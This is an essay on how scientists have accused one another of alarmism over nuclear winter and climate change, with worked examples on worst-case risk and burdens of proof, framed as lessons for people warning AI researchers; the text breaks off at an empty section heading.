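# Expert backlash against alarmist warnings about climate change and nuclear war, and what it implies for warning AI researchers

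## What does it mean to call a warning alarmist?

Critics call a warning "alarmist" when they think it goes further than its evidence. Scientists who agree that a danger is real have often used this word, or similar ones, against one another in disputes over how to describe the danger. In 1983, for example, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan warned that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", months or years of severe cold, and other atmospheric scientists soon contested how severe it would be. Many climate scientists who consider warming dangerous have argued against climate doomism, the claim that nobody can now prevent catastrophic warming or collapse. People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe now face a similar charge, sometimes from the researchers they most want to persuade.

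The word "alarmist" has been part of the climate debate almost from the beginning. Nerlich (2013), in *Moderation impossible*, searched major newspapers and found it in a climate story as early as 1980. It first appeared in a headline in February 1989, when the climatologist James Hansen wrote a *Washington Post* article titled "I'm not being an alarmist about the greenhouse effect". He was answering Patrick Michaels, another climatologist, who had warned against a "politics of fear" in the same newspaper a month earlier. Michaels accepted that the greenhouse effect existed, but he disputed its size and harm and disliked the policies that people were building on it, so "alarmist" already covered several disagreements.

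### Five complaints

A critic who calls a warning alarmist may mean any of the following:

1. The warning contains a false statement.
2. The warner presents an unlikely worst case (a severe outcome that the evidence does not rule out) as the expected outcome.
3. The warner leaves out a condition on which the forecast depends, such as "if emissions keep rising".
4. The warner claims that it is too late to act.
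5. The warner broke the procedures of science, for instance by publicising a result before other scientists had reviewed it.

Each complaint calls for its own kind of evidence. Testing whether a warning is false means comparing its words with the scientific findings, as Risbey (2008) did in *The new climate discourse*. He asked whether the ordinary meanings of expressions common in climate warnings, including "catastrophic", "urgent", "irreversible" and "worse than previously thought", were consistent with the science. On balance, he judged that they were. He also conceded that all of these expressions are imprecise, which limits the result. "Catastrophic" may be a fair word for the severe end of the forecasts, but a reader still wouldn't know how probable that end is.

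Omitting a condition from a warning can do more damage than using a strong adjective. In *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, Sharpe (2019) imagined an adviser telling a frog in a heating pot that, if it does not jump out, its chance of boiling to death is 1 per cent in five minutes and 100 per cent in twenty. Without that condition, the frog is told that it will certainly be dead in twenty minutes, which is false and removes its reason to jump. The omission turns a conditional warning into a claim that it is too late, although the warner may never have believed this.

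Whether researchers followed proper procedure is a separate question from whether their warning is correct. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel, in *Nuclear winter* (1986), a short piece in *Nature*, accused the field of lacking scientific integrity. He objected that researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, that their global models were highly approximate, and that their results had appeared in popular literature before peer review. The ecologist G. M. Woodwell answered the last point in *Scientists on nuclear winter*, a set of letters by Malone, Schluderberg and Woodwell (1986). He replied that scientists had reviewed the study at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences before its public announcement, and that it had circulated widely.

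A critic who makes one of these complaints need not agree with the others. Twenty-eight years later, Emanuel himself defended warnings about unlikely outcomes against the charge of alarmism.

### One danger, three headlines

That defence, *Tail Risk vs. Alarmism* (Emanuel, 2014), begins with an eight-year-old girl who must cross a busy street to catch her school bus. She asks an adult for advice, and the adult replies that she will most probably get across unharmed. The reply is true, but it is terrible advice if there is a 1 per cent chance that a car will hit her and a traffic light five minutes up the road.

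An invented case with numbers shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose that a danger has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1 billion people and a 90 per cent chance of killing 10 million. The most likely toll is 10 million. The expected toll is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

0.10 × 1,000 million + 0.90 × 10 million = 100 million + 9 million = 109 million

It is also true that a billion could die.

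An editor could therefore print "Ten million deaths likely", "Expected toll passes 100 million" or "A billion could die", and defend each one. Emanuel would call the first misleading, because it leaves out a one-in-ten chance of something a hundred times worse. A scientist who thinks the public reads "could" as "will" would object to the third. The climatologist Judith Curry made roughly this objection in 2014 to a statement on climate risk that Emanuel had helped write for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Emanuel quotes her as complaining that the experts were citing very improbable events "as something to be alarmed about".

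The figure of 109 million is certain to be wrong as a forecast, because the toll will be either about a tenth of that number or about nine times as large. It still looks like the sober compromise, and it may be the most useful of the three figures for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Most of the expected toll, 100 million out of 109 million deaths, comes from the outcome that will probably not happen. GiveWell's *Extreme risks* (2013), a review for charitable donors, notes that improbable but extremely harmful effects can also dominate an estimate of the total harm from climate change. Such an estimate depends heavily on the probability of the worst case. If that probability is 1 per cent instead of 10, the expected toll drops from 109 million to about 20 million, yet the headlines "Ten million deaths likely" and "A billion could die" both remain true. Neither headline gives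 the probability of the worst case, which is the number two experts would most need to argue about.

### Two burdens of proof

Many of these quarrels stem from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Some people think a warning is justified once the warner shows that a catastrophe is possible, unless doubters can rule it out, while others think the warner must show that it is likely. In the invented case, "A billion could die" meets the first standard but not the second.

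Two physicists ran into this difference in early 1939, just after news reached New York that a uranium atom splits when it absorbs a neutron. Leo Szilard saw that if the splitting atom released more neutrons, these might split other atoms in a chain reaction, and that somebody might use this to build a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep the idea from the Germans, and he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi this, since Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that a patient with pneumonia would get excited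 about such odds.

Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

Szilard does not report disputing the 10 per cent. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes his recollection that he and Fermi rarely differed on scientific or technical matters but constantly differed over "principles of action". In March Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons, and Fermi's experiment confirmed the result. This settled the probability, but Szilard and Fermi kept arguing about whether to publish, which supports Szilard's account. The historian Lawrence Badash, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), said they differed because Fermi was thinking about a scientific phenomenon and Szilard about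 its political consequences. *Wintry Doom* traces the same split over the word "conservative" through the later debate on greenhouse gases.

People who warn of AI catastrophe are fond of this exchange, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, retells it. It should be treated with some caution as evidence, because the account is Szilard's own and the 10 per cent possibility turned out to be real. Nine times out of ten it would not have, and Szilard would have asked physicists to withhold their results for nothing. Emanuel makes the same point about the girl crossing the street. She will probably cross safely, and the adult who sent her can then mock the one who advised against it.

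The lower burden also has a weakness, because almost any catastrophe is possible in some sense and no one can guard against them all. That burden works for the girl because her precaution takes only five minutes. When a precaution is expensive, showing that the worst case is possible raises the question of whether its probability justifies the cost, but does not answer it.

### "Effective" and "honest"

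The climatologist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known description of the dilemma facing scientists who issue warnings in an October 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that he and his colleagues were bound as scientists to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but that as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he went on, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He said that no formula could solve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

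Critics have often left that sentence out. *The Schneider Quote* (2009), a post on the blog ClimateSight, prints the full remark beside the version in a *Detroit News* editorial, which omitted the closing sentence, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the passage about caveats. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to Schneider the advice that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon himself told the editor of *APS News*, the physics newsletter that had printed the quotation, that it was wrong.

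Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been deploring the soundbite, because nobody on television gets time to cover the caveats or present all the plausible threats. He proposed using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and producing a range of writings, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the long one. He also urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

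The full text refutes the charge that Schneider recommended lying, but several readers of the ClimateSight post found it nearly as troubling as the shortened quotation. They had a point, because both versions include the sentence about making little mention of doubts. In the invented case, a hurried speaker would leave out the 90 per cent, which is the doubt.

Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, objected that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence the public and policy, and never for a researcher who discusses the latest finding with a journalist. Schneider's experience suggests that the distinction is less clear. In a broadcast discussion shortly before his death in 2010, which Curry reproduces, he said that it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones. He called his own refusal to take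 "10% risks" with the planet's life support a personal value. But when he described a whole range of outcomes and then read that he was certain of the worst, he had been misrepresented, and that can also happen to a scientist who isn't advocating a policy.

### The public, governments and fellow experts

Whether a warning is alarmist depends heavily on who hears it. A member of the public may hear only one sentence and have no chance to ask how likely the outcome is. Emanuel reports that most climate scientists avoid mentioning unlikely outcomes at all, because they fear the public will think they are trying to scare people into action.

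Governments need to hear about severe outcomes even when they are unlikely. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Climate change risk assessment* recommends treating climate change like a threat to national security, by asking what is the worst that could happen and how likely that is. Sutton (2018), in *ESD Ideas*, proposed that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, state how likely a severe outcome is and, separately, what would follow if it occurred. For example, a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation is very unlikely this century, but it would have large and rapid effects on the climate around the North Atlantic. Sutton expected critics to call this scaremongering and thought them misguided, because policymakers care about risk and not just likelihood.

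Fellow experts can check a warning's calculations, and they judge the person giving it by the customs of their field. One of these customs is restraint, which Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) describe as a norm that inclines scientists to understatement. Warnings also seldom reach only their intended audience. The nuclear winter team did its work mainly for the public, according to the American Institute of Physics, and other scientists then held that work to the standards of a scientific paper.

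Someone who warns experts may also ask them to give something up. In 1939 Szilard wanted secrecy and did not try to alarm the public. He and his friends approached the US Navy, without result, and then President Roosevelt, through a letter signed by Albert Einstein. The letter led to a government committee that October. Szilard also wanted other physicists to keep quiet about their own discoveries. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in France to propose that nobody publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. Joliot's group found the neutrons and sent the result to *Nature*.

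## Why did the nuclear winter warning divide scientists in the 1980s?

Scientists disagreed about how much smoke a nuclear war would make, how long it would stay in the air and how cold the ground would get, though everyone in the dispute accepted that smoke blocks sunlight. Many also disliked how Carl Sagan had publicized the result. Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, announced it in a Sunday magazine almost eight weeks before the scientific paper appeared. He then used it to argue for scrapping more than nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons.

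### From burning cities to frozen ground

The idea of nuclear winter was something of an afterthought. In 1982 the editors of the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* asked Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, to cover the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. According to Brian Martin's (1988) sociological study of the controversy, Crutzen and his colleague John Birks began with the ozone layer. They found less damage than earlier researchers had feared, because the superpowers had been replacing their biggest bombs with smaller ones that carry less nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. Then they happened to think about fires. Quick calculations suggested that the smoke could absorb much of the sunlight, and they subtitled their paper "twilight at noon". They did not calculate how far temperatures would drop.

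Three of the scientists who calculated how nuclear war would affect the climate, Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon, came to the question after studying the dust storm that covered Mars when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971. The dust had warmed the Martian air and cooled the ground beneath it. According to Sagan's article in *Parade*, the Sunday magazine, they tested the same kind of calculation on volcanic eruptions and then began working with Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years. Thomas Ackerman was the fifth author, and the group became known as TTAPS, after the initials of their surnames.

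The nuclear winter argument starts with warheads exploding in the air above cities and setting fires that give off black, sooty smoke. A warhead that explodes on the ground, at a missile silo for example, mostly throws up dust, which matters less because dust tends to scatter sunlight while soot absorbs it. In 1985 *Physics Today* put the cooling from dust at about 1°C, compared with a maximum of about 35°C in the first calculations that included soot.

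The effect of the smoke depends heavily on how high it rises. Smoke from an ordinary city fire stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain can wash it out. A firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in winds from every side, may push some of its smoke into the stratosphere, above the weather. There the soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. The ground below cools because it receives little sunlight but keeps losing heat as infrared radiation, which passes through the smoke more easily than sunlight does. The warm layer of air also slows the vertical mixing that would bring the smoke down.

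In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) explained why hundreds of megatons of bomb tests had not already chilled the planet. The tests had taken place over many years, above deserts, tundra and coral atolls, and had set no fires.

To estimate the smoke, the team multiplied the area burned by the fuel burned on each unit of area and by the share of that fuel that turns into smoke. Their main case, or baseline, was a war of 5,000 megatons (equal to 5 billion tons of TNT) in 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive power falling on urban or industrial targets. With the inputs that Sagan listed, the sums come out as follows:

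Inner cities: 12,000 km² × 100,000 tonnes per km² × 0.011 = 13 million tonnes of smoke

Suburbs: 230,000 km² × 15,000 tonnes per km² × 0.036 = 124 million tonnes of smoke

The suburbs therefore supplied about nine-tenths of the smoke from cities. The team's full total, which included wildfires, was 225 million tons.

The TTAPS team fed this smoke into a one-dimensional computer model, which represented a single column of air under sunlight averaged over the year, with no winds to carry smoke sideways. In the baseline case, the average land temperature in the Northern Hemisphere fell to minus 23°C after three weeks and took three months to climb back above freezing, according to *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), a hostile but detailed article in the magazine *Reason*. In the abstract of their paper, the team gave a range of minus 15 to minus 25°C and called their results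 "necessarily imprecise".

The team was most surprised by a much smaller war, in which 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, all exploded over cities and produced about two months of frost. The number of cities on fire mattered far more than the total explosive power. The smoke assumptions also contributed to the frost, since the team assumed that 3.3 per cent of the burned fuel in the inner cities turned into smoke in this case, compared with 1.1 per cent in the baseline.

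The 100-megaton case assumed 1,000 bombs, all exploding over cities. Martin thinks many readers misunderstood it, either taking it to mean that any war of that size would cause a nuclear winter or picturing a hundred bombs on a hundred cities. A military planner with 100 megatons would probably aim at other targets, burning few cities and causing little cooling. Sagan stated in *Parade* and *Foreign Affairs* that the bombs had to explode over cities, but this condition was easy to leave out. The person who summarised the paper by Turco, Toon and colleagues for NASA's catalogue wrote that "only 100 Mtons would be sufficient" for months of freezing, in a sentence that didn't mention cities.

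### A Sunday magazine before the journal

The team presented its findings to almost 100 scientists at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Sagan's article came out on 30 October in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. A two-day conference opened in Washington the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. Sagan began his Halloween talk by wishing that what he had to tell were "only a ghost story", according to The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, with a companion paper on the biological effects by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and nineteen co-authors, including Sagan. The *Foreign Affairs* article followed about a week later.

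Sagan had reasons for this order. Some officials in the Reagan administration believed the United States could win a nuclear war, or at least survive one. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Sagan thought convincing them of the danger would take more than science.

Sagan's *Parade* article is more careful than its reputation suggests, though it gives the land temperature as minus 25°C, the coldest figure in the abstract's range. He wrote that there was "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". But he also said that the oceans would not freeze, that there would probably be no ice age, and that the team might have left out something that would make the effects more modest. He then asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it is more conservative to assume that the results will be better than calculated or worse.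 Szilard and Fermi had also disagreed in 1939 about what counted as conservative.

He was less cautious about how far other scientists agreed. He wrote that more than 100 of them had scrutinised the results and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute. Within months, several scientists had published objections that went well beyond details.

### A threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads

Sagan had written in *Parade* that the threshold for nuclear winter was very low, and in *Foreign Affairs* he estimated it. He argued that the effects would rapidly become severe once fires had sent about 100 million tonnes of smoke into the air at roughly the same time, which he thought would take "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, so the world would have to give up more than 90 per cent of its arsenal to get below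 the threshold.

He had two main arguments for doing so. First, no computer fault, misjudgement or madman could set off the climatic catastrophe if arsenals were below the threshold, whereas above it everyone depended on the good sense of all present and future leaders of the nuclear powers. Second, the threshold made a surprise attack irrational, because destroying the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command centres would take at least 2,200 warheads, enough to cause severe cold in the attacker's own country even if the victim did not retaliate.

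Sagan estimated that the United States had crossed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966. He compared the arms control plans under discussion by how soon each would bring the arsenals back below it. One plan, called Build-Down, let each side modernise its missiles if it gave up older warheads, and at the proposed pace it would have taken until about 2020. Sagan thought this was too slow. He preferred to halve the arsenals first and then cut them further, which might reach the threshold by 2000.

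Sagan's policy depended heavily on the threshold for nuclear winter, which was one of the weaker parts of the science. Martin points out that a sharp threshold is convenient for anyone who wants to say how far arsenals must fall. Most of the team's war scenarios produced similar amounts of soot from very different amounts of explosive, which also helped create the impression of a sharp threshold. Scenarios with a wider range of soot would have made the outcome look more sensitive to the choice of targets. Later researchers, including Turco and Ackerman, discounted or qualified the idea of a threshold. Sagan had called his figure crude from the start, but he treated the uncertainty as a reason to aim below the lower end of his range, which made the cuts he was asking for even larger.

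### Smoke without gaps

Writing in *Nature*, several well-known scientists attacked the modelling. The journal's editor, John Maddox, published a comment titled "Nuclear winter not yet established" in March 1984. That August, the physicists Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and S. Fred Singer both used the journal to criticise the calculations.

Some objections concerned the TTAPS team's assumption that the smoke appeared all at once and spread evenly over the whole hemisphere. The article in *Reason* called this a worst-case assumption, because any gap in the smoke lets in extra light. Suppose that an even layer of smoke lets through 2 per cent of the sunlight. If the same smoke covers only half the area at twice the thickness, almost no light gets through there, but the other half is in full sun and the average rises to 50 per cent. By comparison, halving the amount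 of smoke in an even layer raises the average to about 14 per cent. The half-covered case exaggerates the objection, since winds would start to close the gaps within days or weeks, but the TTAPS model contained no winds and could not show how fast.

Teller's main point was that rain made it doubtful that smoke could last for months in the lower atmosphere. The water in the atmosphere weighed about 10,000 times more than the smoke in the baseline scenario, and that water evaporates and rains out roughly once a week. At the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, the physicist Joyce Penner simulated the smoke from a one-megaton explosion. In her simulation, half of the smoke that reached the stratosphere soon fell back into the weather below, and she estimated that enough water condensed in the rest to produce rain.

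In a 1986 piece in *Nature*, Kerry Emanuel accused nuclear winter research of lacking integrity. He was introducing a new study by B. W. Golding and three colleagues, who had simulated the first hours of a single smoke plume. After twelve hours, air in the simulated plume was rising at up to 20 centimetres a second, fast enough for water to condense even in fairly dry surroundings. Rain might then remove much of the smoke before it spread over a continent, whereas most nuclear winter calculations began with the smoke already spread that far. Emanuel noted that the new model did not explicitly treat how water and smoke particles interact, but he welcomed it as a step in turning the subject from "a means of political advocacy to a scientific exercise".

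The assumed height of the smoke was also open to criticism. The TTAPS team assumed that 5 per cent of urban fires would become firestorms, with smoke rising as high as 19 kilometres. According to *Reason*, smoke from the firestorms that Allied bombing caused in Hamburg and Dresden during the Second World War had not risen above 10 kilometres. Singer went further than most critics. He recalled, in a piece published by the Independent Institute, that his later analysis pointed to a strong initial warming, a "nuclear summer", because the explosions would carry water vapour into the stratosphere and form high clouds.

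The oceans were a different sort of problem, because TTAPS discussed them openly in its text. The sea holds so much heat that it would hardly cool, and it would warm the coasts and eventually the interiors of continents. But Martin found that readers mostly remembered the tables and the abstract, which featured the extreme temperatures on land.

Turco, Toon, Ackerman and their co-authors replied to critics of the TTAPS study in *Nature* with *"Nuclear winter" to be taken seriously* (1984). They had good answers to some of them. For instance, critics who compared nuclear war to a volcanic eruption had overlooked the difference between soot and volcanic dust. Martin also noticed that the critics had offered no models of their own. They listed what was missing from other people's models, which can show that a forecast is uncertain but cannot provide a better one.

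The amount of smoke remained the hardest thing to settle. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), another paper in *Nature*, reviewed the published estimates and concluded that they allowed either massive or comparatively minor effects on climate. The range was so wide because the estimates multiply several uncertain factors. If each of three factors could be half or double the chosen value, their product could be anything from an eighth of the estimate to eight times it.

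### Extinction and the worst case

The companion paper drew the most criticism for its worst-case assumptions. Ehrlich and his co-authors based their account on a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the TTAPS baseline. The atmospheric scientist Michael MacCracken described the history of this choice in a letter to Martin. An early draft of the TTAPS paper had used 10,000 megatons as its baseline. After comments from other scientists, the team corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and halved the size of the war. The two changes cancelled out, so the baseline climate stayed the same. The 10,000-megaton war became a "severe" case in the TTAPS paper, but Ehrlich's group kept it as their main case.

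Martin lists several other choices that pushed in the same direction. The biologists applied land temperatures to the whole globe. They warned of extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, without mentioning that smaller warheads had made this much less likely. In discussing food shortages, they did not consider that people in rich countries could eat the grain they normally feed to animals, or that poor countries could plant food instead of export crops.

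Ehrlich and his colleagues also wrote that human extinction might follow, but they didn't explain how everyone would die. Martin observes that they raised extinction only in their paper's summary and conclusion. His counterexample is Tasmania, which is far enough south to escape the worst of the cold. It has hydroelectric power for heating and enough sheep to carry a modest population through a failed harvest.

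In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan quoted a stronger passage from the biologists' paper, which said that almost any realistic nuclear war between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction event at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. The passage ended with the weaker claim that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Seitz (1986) pointed out in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that the claim about the dinosaurs did not appear in the paper that *Science* printed. Sagan had cited the paper while it was still in press, and so gave policymakers a sentence that the final version did not contain.

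Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted as long as a typical successful species, some 500 trillion people were still to be born, which made extinction about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. By that estimate, even a small chance of extinction outweighs all the other harm a war could do. Sagan gave no figure for that chance, and wrote only that it is wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small".

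Martin traces much of the dispute to the two sides' different burdens of proof. Ehrlich, Sagan and their colleagues thought they had to show that the worst cases might happen, and the biologists wrote that decision-makers "should be fully apprised" of the possible consequences. The critics thought they should look for the most likely outcome, so they counted each unknown in the models against the warning. Martin cites a 1985 article by George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel as an example of the critics' approach. The two sides drew different conclusions from the same gaps in the evidence, without misreading each other's calculations. For example, uncertainty about how quickly rain removes soot made the critics doubt the warning, while Sagan saw it as a reason for concern.

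Sagan opened his article by stating that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, and Seitz began his attack by quoting that sentence.

### The public-relations agency and the stock consultant

Some scientists who might have accepted uncertain results objected to the campaign to publicise them. The organisers of the Washington conference had hired a public-relations agency, Porter Novelli, months before the paper appeared. Seitz put the retainer at $80,000, and *Reason* reported that the campaign eventually cost $100,000. The agency's head told a newsletter for science writers that the American invasion of Grenada, which came days before the conference, had helped the campaign. The authorities had restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters soon needed another story.

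Seitz, then a visiting scholar at Harvard, also complained that the work had avoided normal peer review. He said Sagan and his colleagues had shown it to "a chosen few" at the April meeting and had left 136 pages of supporting data out of the *Science* paper, noting only that they were in preparation. Sagan had said in late 1983 that the team had waited so long to publish because the work needed peer review. *Science* did publish the paper, so the charge that it escaped review altogether is hard to sustain. The complaint about the missing data is stronger, since other researchers needed the data to check the model.

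Politics was harder to discuss, because the TTAPS team preferred to present its work purely as science. The organisers of the Washington conference had ruled out any talk of policy. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would amount to suicide, Sagan replied that this was a policy question he did not want to discuss at length. When Nader pressed him, Sagan said that if "Nation A" struck first at "Nation B", Nation A would have an excellent chance of having committed suicide, even if Nation B did nothing. Martin wonders whether the same answer would have counted as policy if Sagan had named the United States and the Soviet Union.

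Seitz argued that peace activists had wanted a new way to dramatise the horrors of nuclear war and that sympathetic scientists had supplied it. He mocked the TTAPS model as a "bone-dry billiard ball" because it represented the earth without continents or oceans, under a sun that shone day and night at a third of its strength. He feared that the nuclear winter warning would weaken NATO, whose strategy depended on being willing to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked in Europe.

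The critics had politics too. According to the American Institute of Physics, most of the early ones opposed nuclear disarmament. Maddox had written a book against environmental doomsaying in 1972, and Teller wanted the United States to be able to fight a nuclear war in order to prevent one. Singer had earlier challenged claims that supersonic airliners would badly damage the ozone layer. On the other side, Ehrlich had been warning of environmental disaster since *The Population Bomb*. Martin thinks such views shape which assumptions seem natural to a scientist when there is little evidence, but not that they make the scientist wrong.

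Rathjens does not fit this pattern. He was a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and chaired the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for arms control, so he shared much of Sagan's aim. Seitz nevertheless quotes him as calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". In his *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan had thanked Rathjens for discussing or reviewing an earlier version. In the same note, he thanked Teller and two other physicists whom Seitz would quote against him, Freeman Dyson and Victor Weisskopf, and added that none of them was responsible for the article's conclusions.

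People who accepted that a nuclear winter was possible did not necessarily accept Sagan's policy. Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess the research, and *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes the department's 1985 report. The department concluded that the findings only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the United States could not relax its standards for deterrence in the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders. An article in *Reason* used the possibility of nuclear winter to argue for missile defence and for aiming at military sites instead of cities.

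The TTAPS team answered Seitz in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* in November 1986. They defended the review of their work, pointed to studies that supported it and mentioned their Leo Szilard Award from the American Physical Society. Turco also wrote to *The National Interest*, which had printed a longer version of Seitz's article, but his letter was never published. In it, he described Seitz as "actually a stock investment consultant" who was "dabbling in atmospheric physics", and said Seitz had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific work.

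Martin checked these claims and found at least some were inaccurate. Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard at the time. He had earlier worked for an investment firm, but as its director of technology assessment, and he had been the main author of peer-reviewed papers. The team had questioned Seitz's credibility and barely addressed his political argument. Martin suspects they could not easily have addressed it, because admitting that politics had influenced the research at all would have damaged their claim to be objective.

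### Quotations that did not all hold up

Seitz's article was persuasive partly because it quoted several damning remarks by eminent physicists. Martin wrote to the people quoted and asked each whether the quotation was correct and whether it reflected his views.

Dyson was asked whether he had called the TTAPS paper "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" and whether he had said that he would not speak out for fear of seeming to favour nuclear war. He answered no to both questions, adding that he did not believe he had ever said it but could not prove that. Richard Feynman, quoted as saying that "these guys" did not know what they were talking about, could not remember whether the words were exact. Jonathan Katz confirmed his quotation, in which he offered "humbug" as a six-letter alternative to a four-letter word. Michael McElroy of Harvard, quoted as saying that the team had "stacked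 the deck", never replied.

Seitz quoted Weisskopf as saying that the science was terrible but perhaps the psychology was good. Weisskopf did not remember saying so, and thought he might have called the science "unreliable". He told Martin that nuclear winter was not yet proved but was "made rather plausible", a much milder judgement than the one Seitz printed. But not remembering the remark is also weaker than the denial reported in the TTAPS letter, which listed Weisskopf among people who "forcefully deny" their quotations.

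The worst muddle concerned Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at MIT. Seitz had quoted him as the source for a Soviet scientist who supposedly told the April meeting, "You guys are fools." The TTAPS scientists replied in their letter that the transcript contained no such remark and that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". Tsipis, however, wrote in a memo that he had told Seitz about a Russian who, during a discussion of one-dimensional models, objected to using climate models as if the war itself would not disturb the atmosphere. He believed that Seitz had made this sound like a criticism of three-dimensional models too, which Seitz disputed. When Sagan telephoned, he and Tsipis decided that the distinction was too hard to explain to newspaper readers. They agreed that Sagan should simply say Tsipis denied discussing the three-dimensional model with Seitz, but the letter simplified this further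 into a denial of everything.

Martin concludes that both sides trimmed the remarks to suit their case. None of the physicists he mentions was an active researcher on nuclear winter, so even accurate quotations would have been weak evidence about soot or rain. Even so, Seitz (2016) reprinted the remarks attributed to Dyson and Feynman in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, which appears in a collection dated 2016 on his own website.

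### "Nuclear autumn"

Seitz's best scientific evidence came from two researchers who had helped to develop the subject. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who later described the "double ethical bind", worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Their three-dimensional models included the winds, oceans and continents that the TTAPS model lacked. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), published in *Foreign Affairs* that summer, reported a milder outcome, which became known as "nuclear autumn". They wrote that the global apocalyptic conclusions of the first studies now had "a vanishingly low level of probability".

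Sagan had expected some of this. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, he acknowledged that air circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40°C to 30°C, but he left this correction out of the rest of his argument "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that might have made the cold last longer. A safety margin makes sense when an engineer designs a bridge, but in a forecast it can look like exaggeration, especially when readers do not know it is there.

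Seitz thought the reappraisal had settled the matter, and wrote that "by June 1986 it was over". According to Seitz, Schneider told a meeting at a NASA laboratory that July temperatures in the middle of the United States might stay above 50°F (10°C) even after a severe 6,500-megaton war. Seitz compared this to the coolest days of summer.

The result was more serious than the comparison suggests. July in that region normally averages in the mid-20s Celsius, so at the bottom of Schneider's range the drop would be around 15°C. Sagan had cited an estimate by two agricultural scientists that a fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn production even if farms and transport were intact. Whole crops could therefore be lost without a frost. The new models had removed most of the evidence for a frozen continent and for human extinction, but they had not shown that people would have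 enough to eat.

Schneider protested in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* on 25 November 1986. He and Thompson had found the cooling milder than the first studies suggested, but they did not accept that this overturned the basic points about nuclear winter. In February 1987 scientists from an international project on the environmental effects of nuclear war met in Bangkok and issued a statement titled "Severe global-scale nuclear war effects reaffirmed". According to Martin's summary, the project's main conclusion was that a nuclear war might kill more people in countries that stayed out of it than in those that fought.

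## Who turned out to be right about nuclear winter, and what did the dispute cost?

Both sides were partly right. Later research supports the TTAPS team's main claim, that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet if enough of it rose above the rain, but gives little support to Sagan's sharp threshold or to human extinction. The estimate of how much smoke would rise that high was the weakest step in the argument in 1983, and scientists still disagree about it.

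### After a large war

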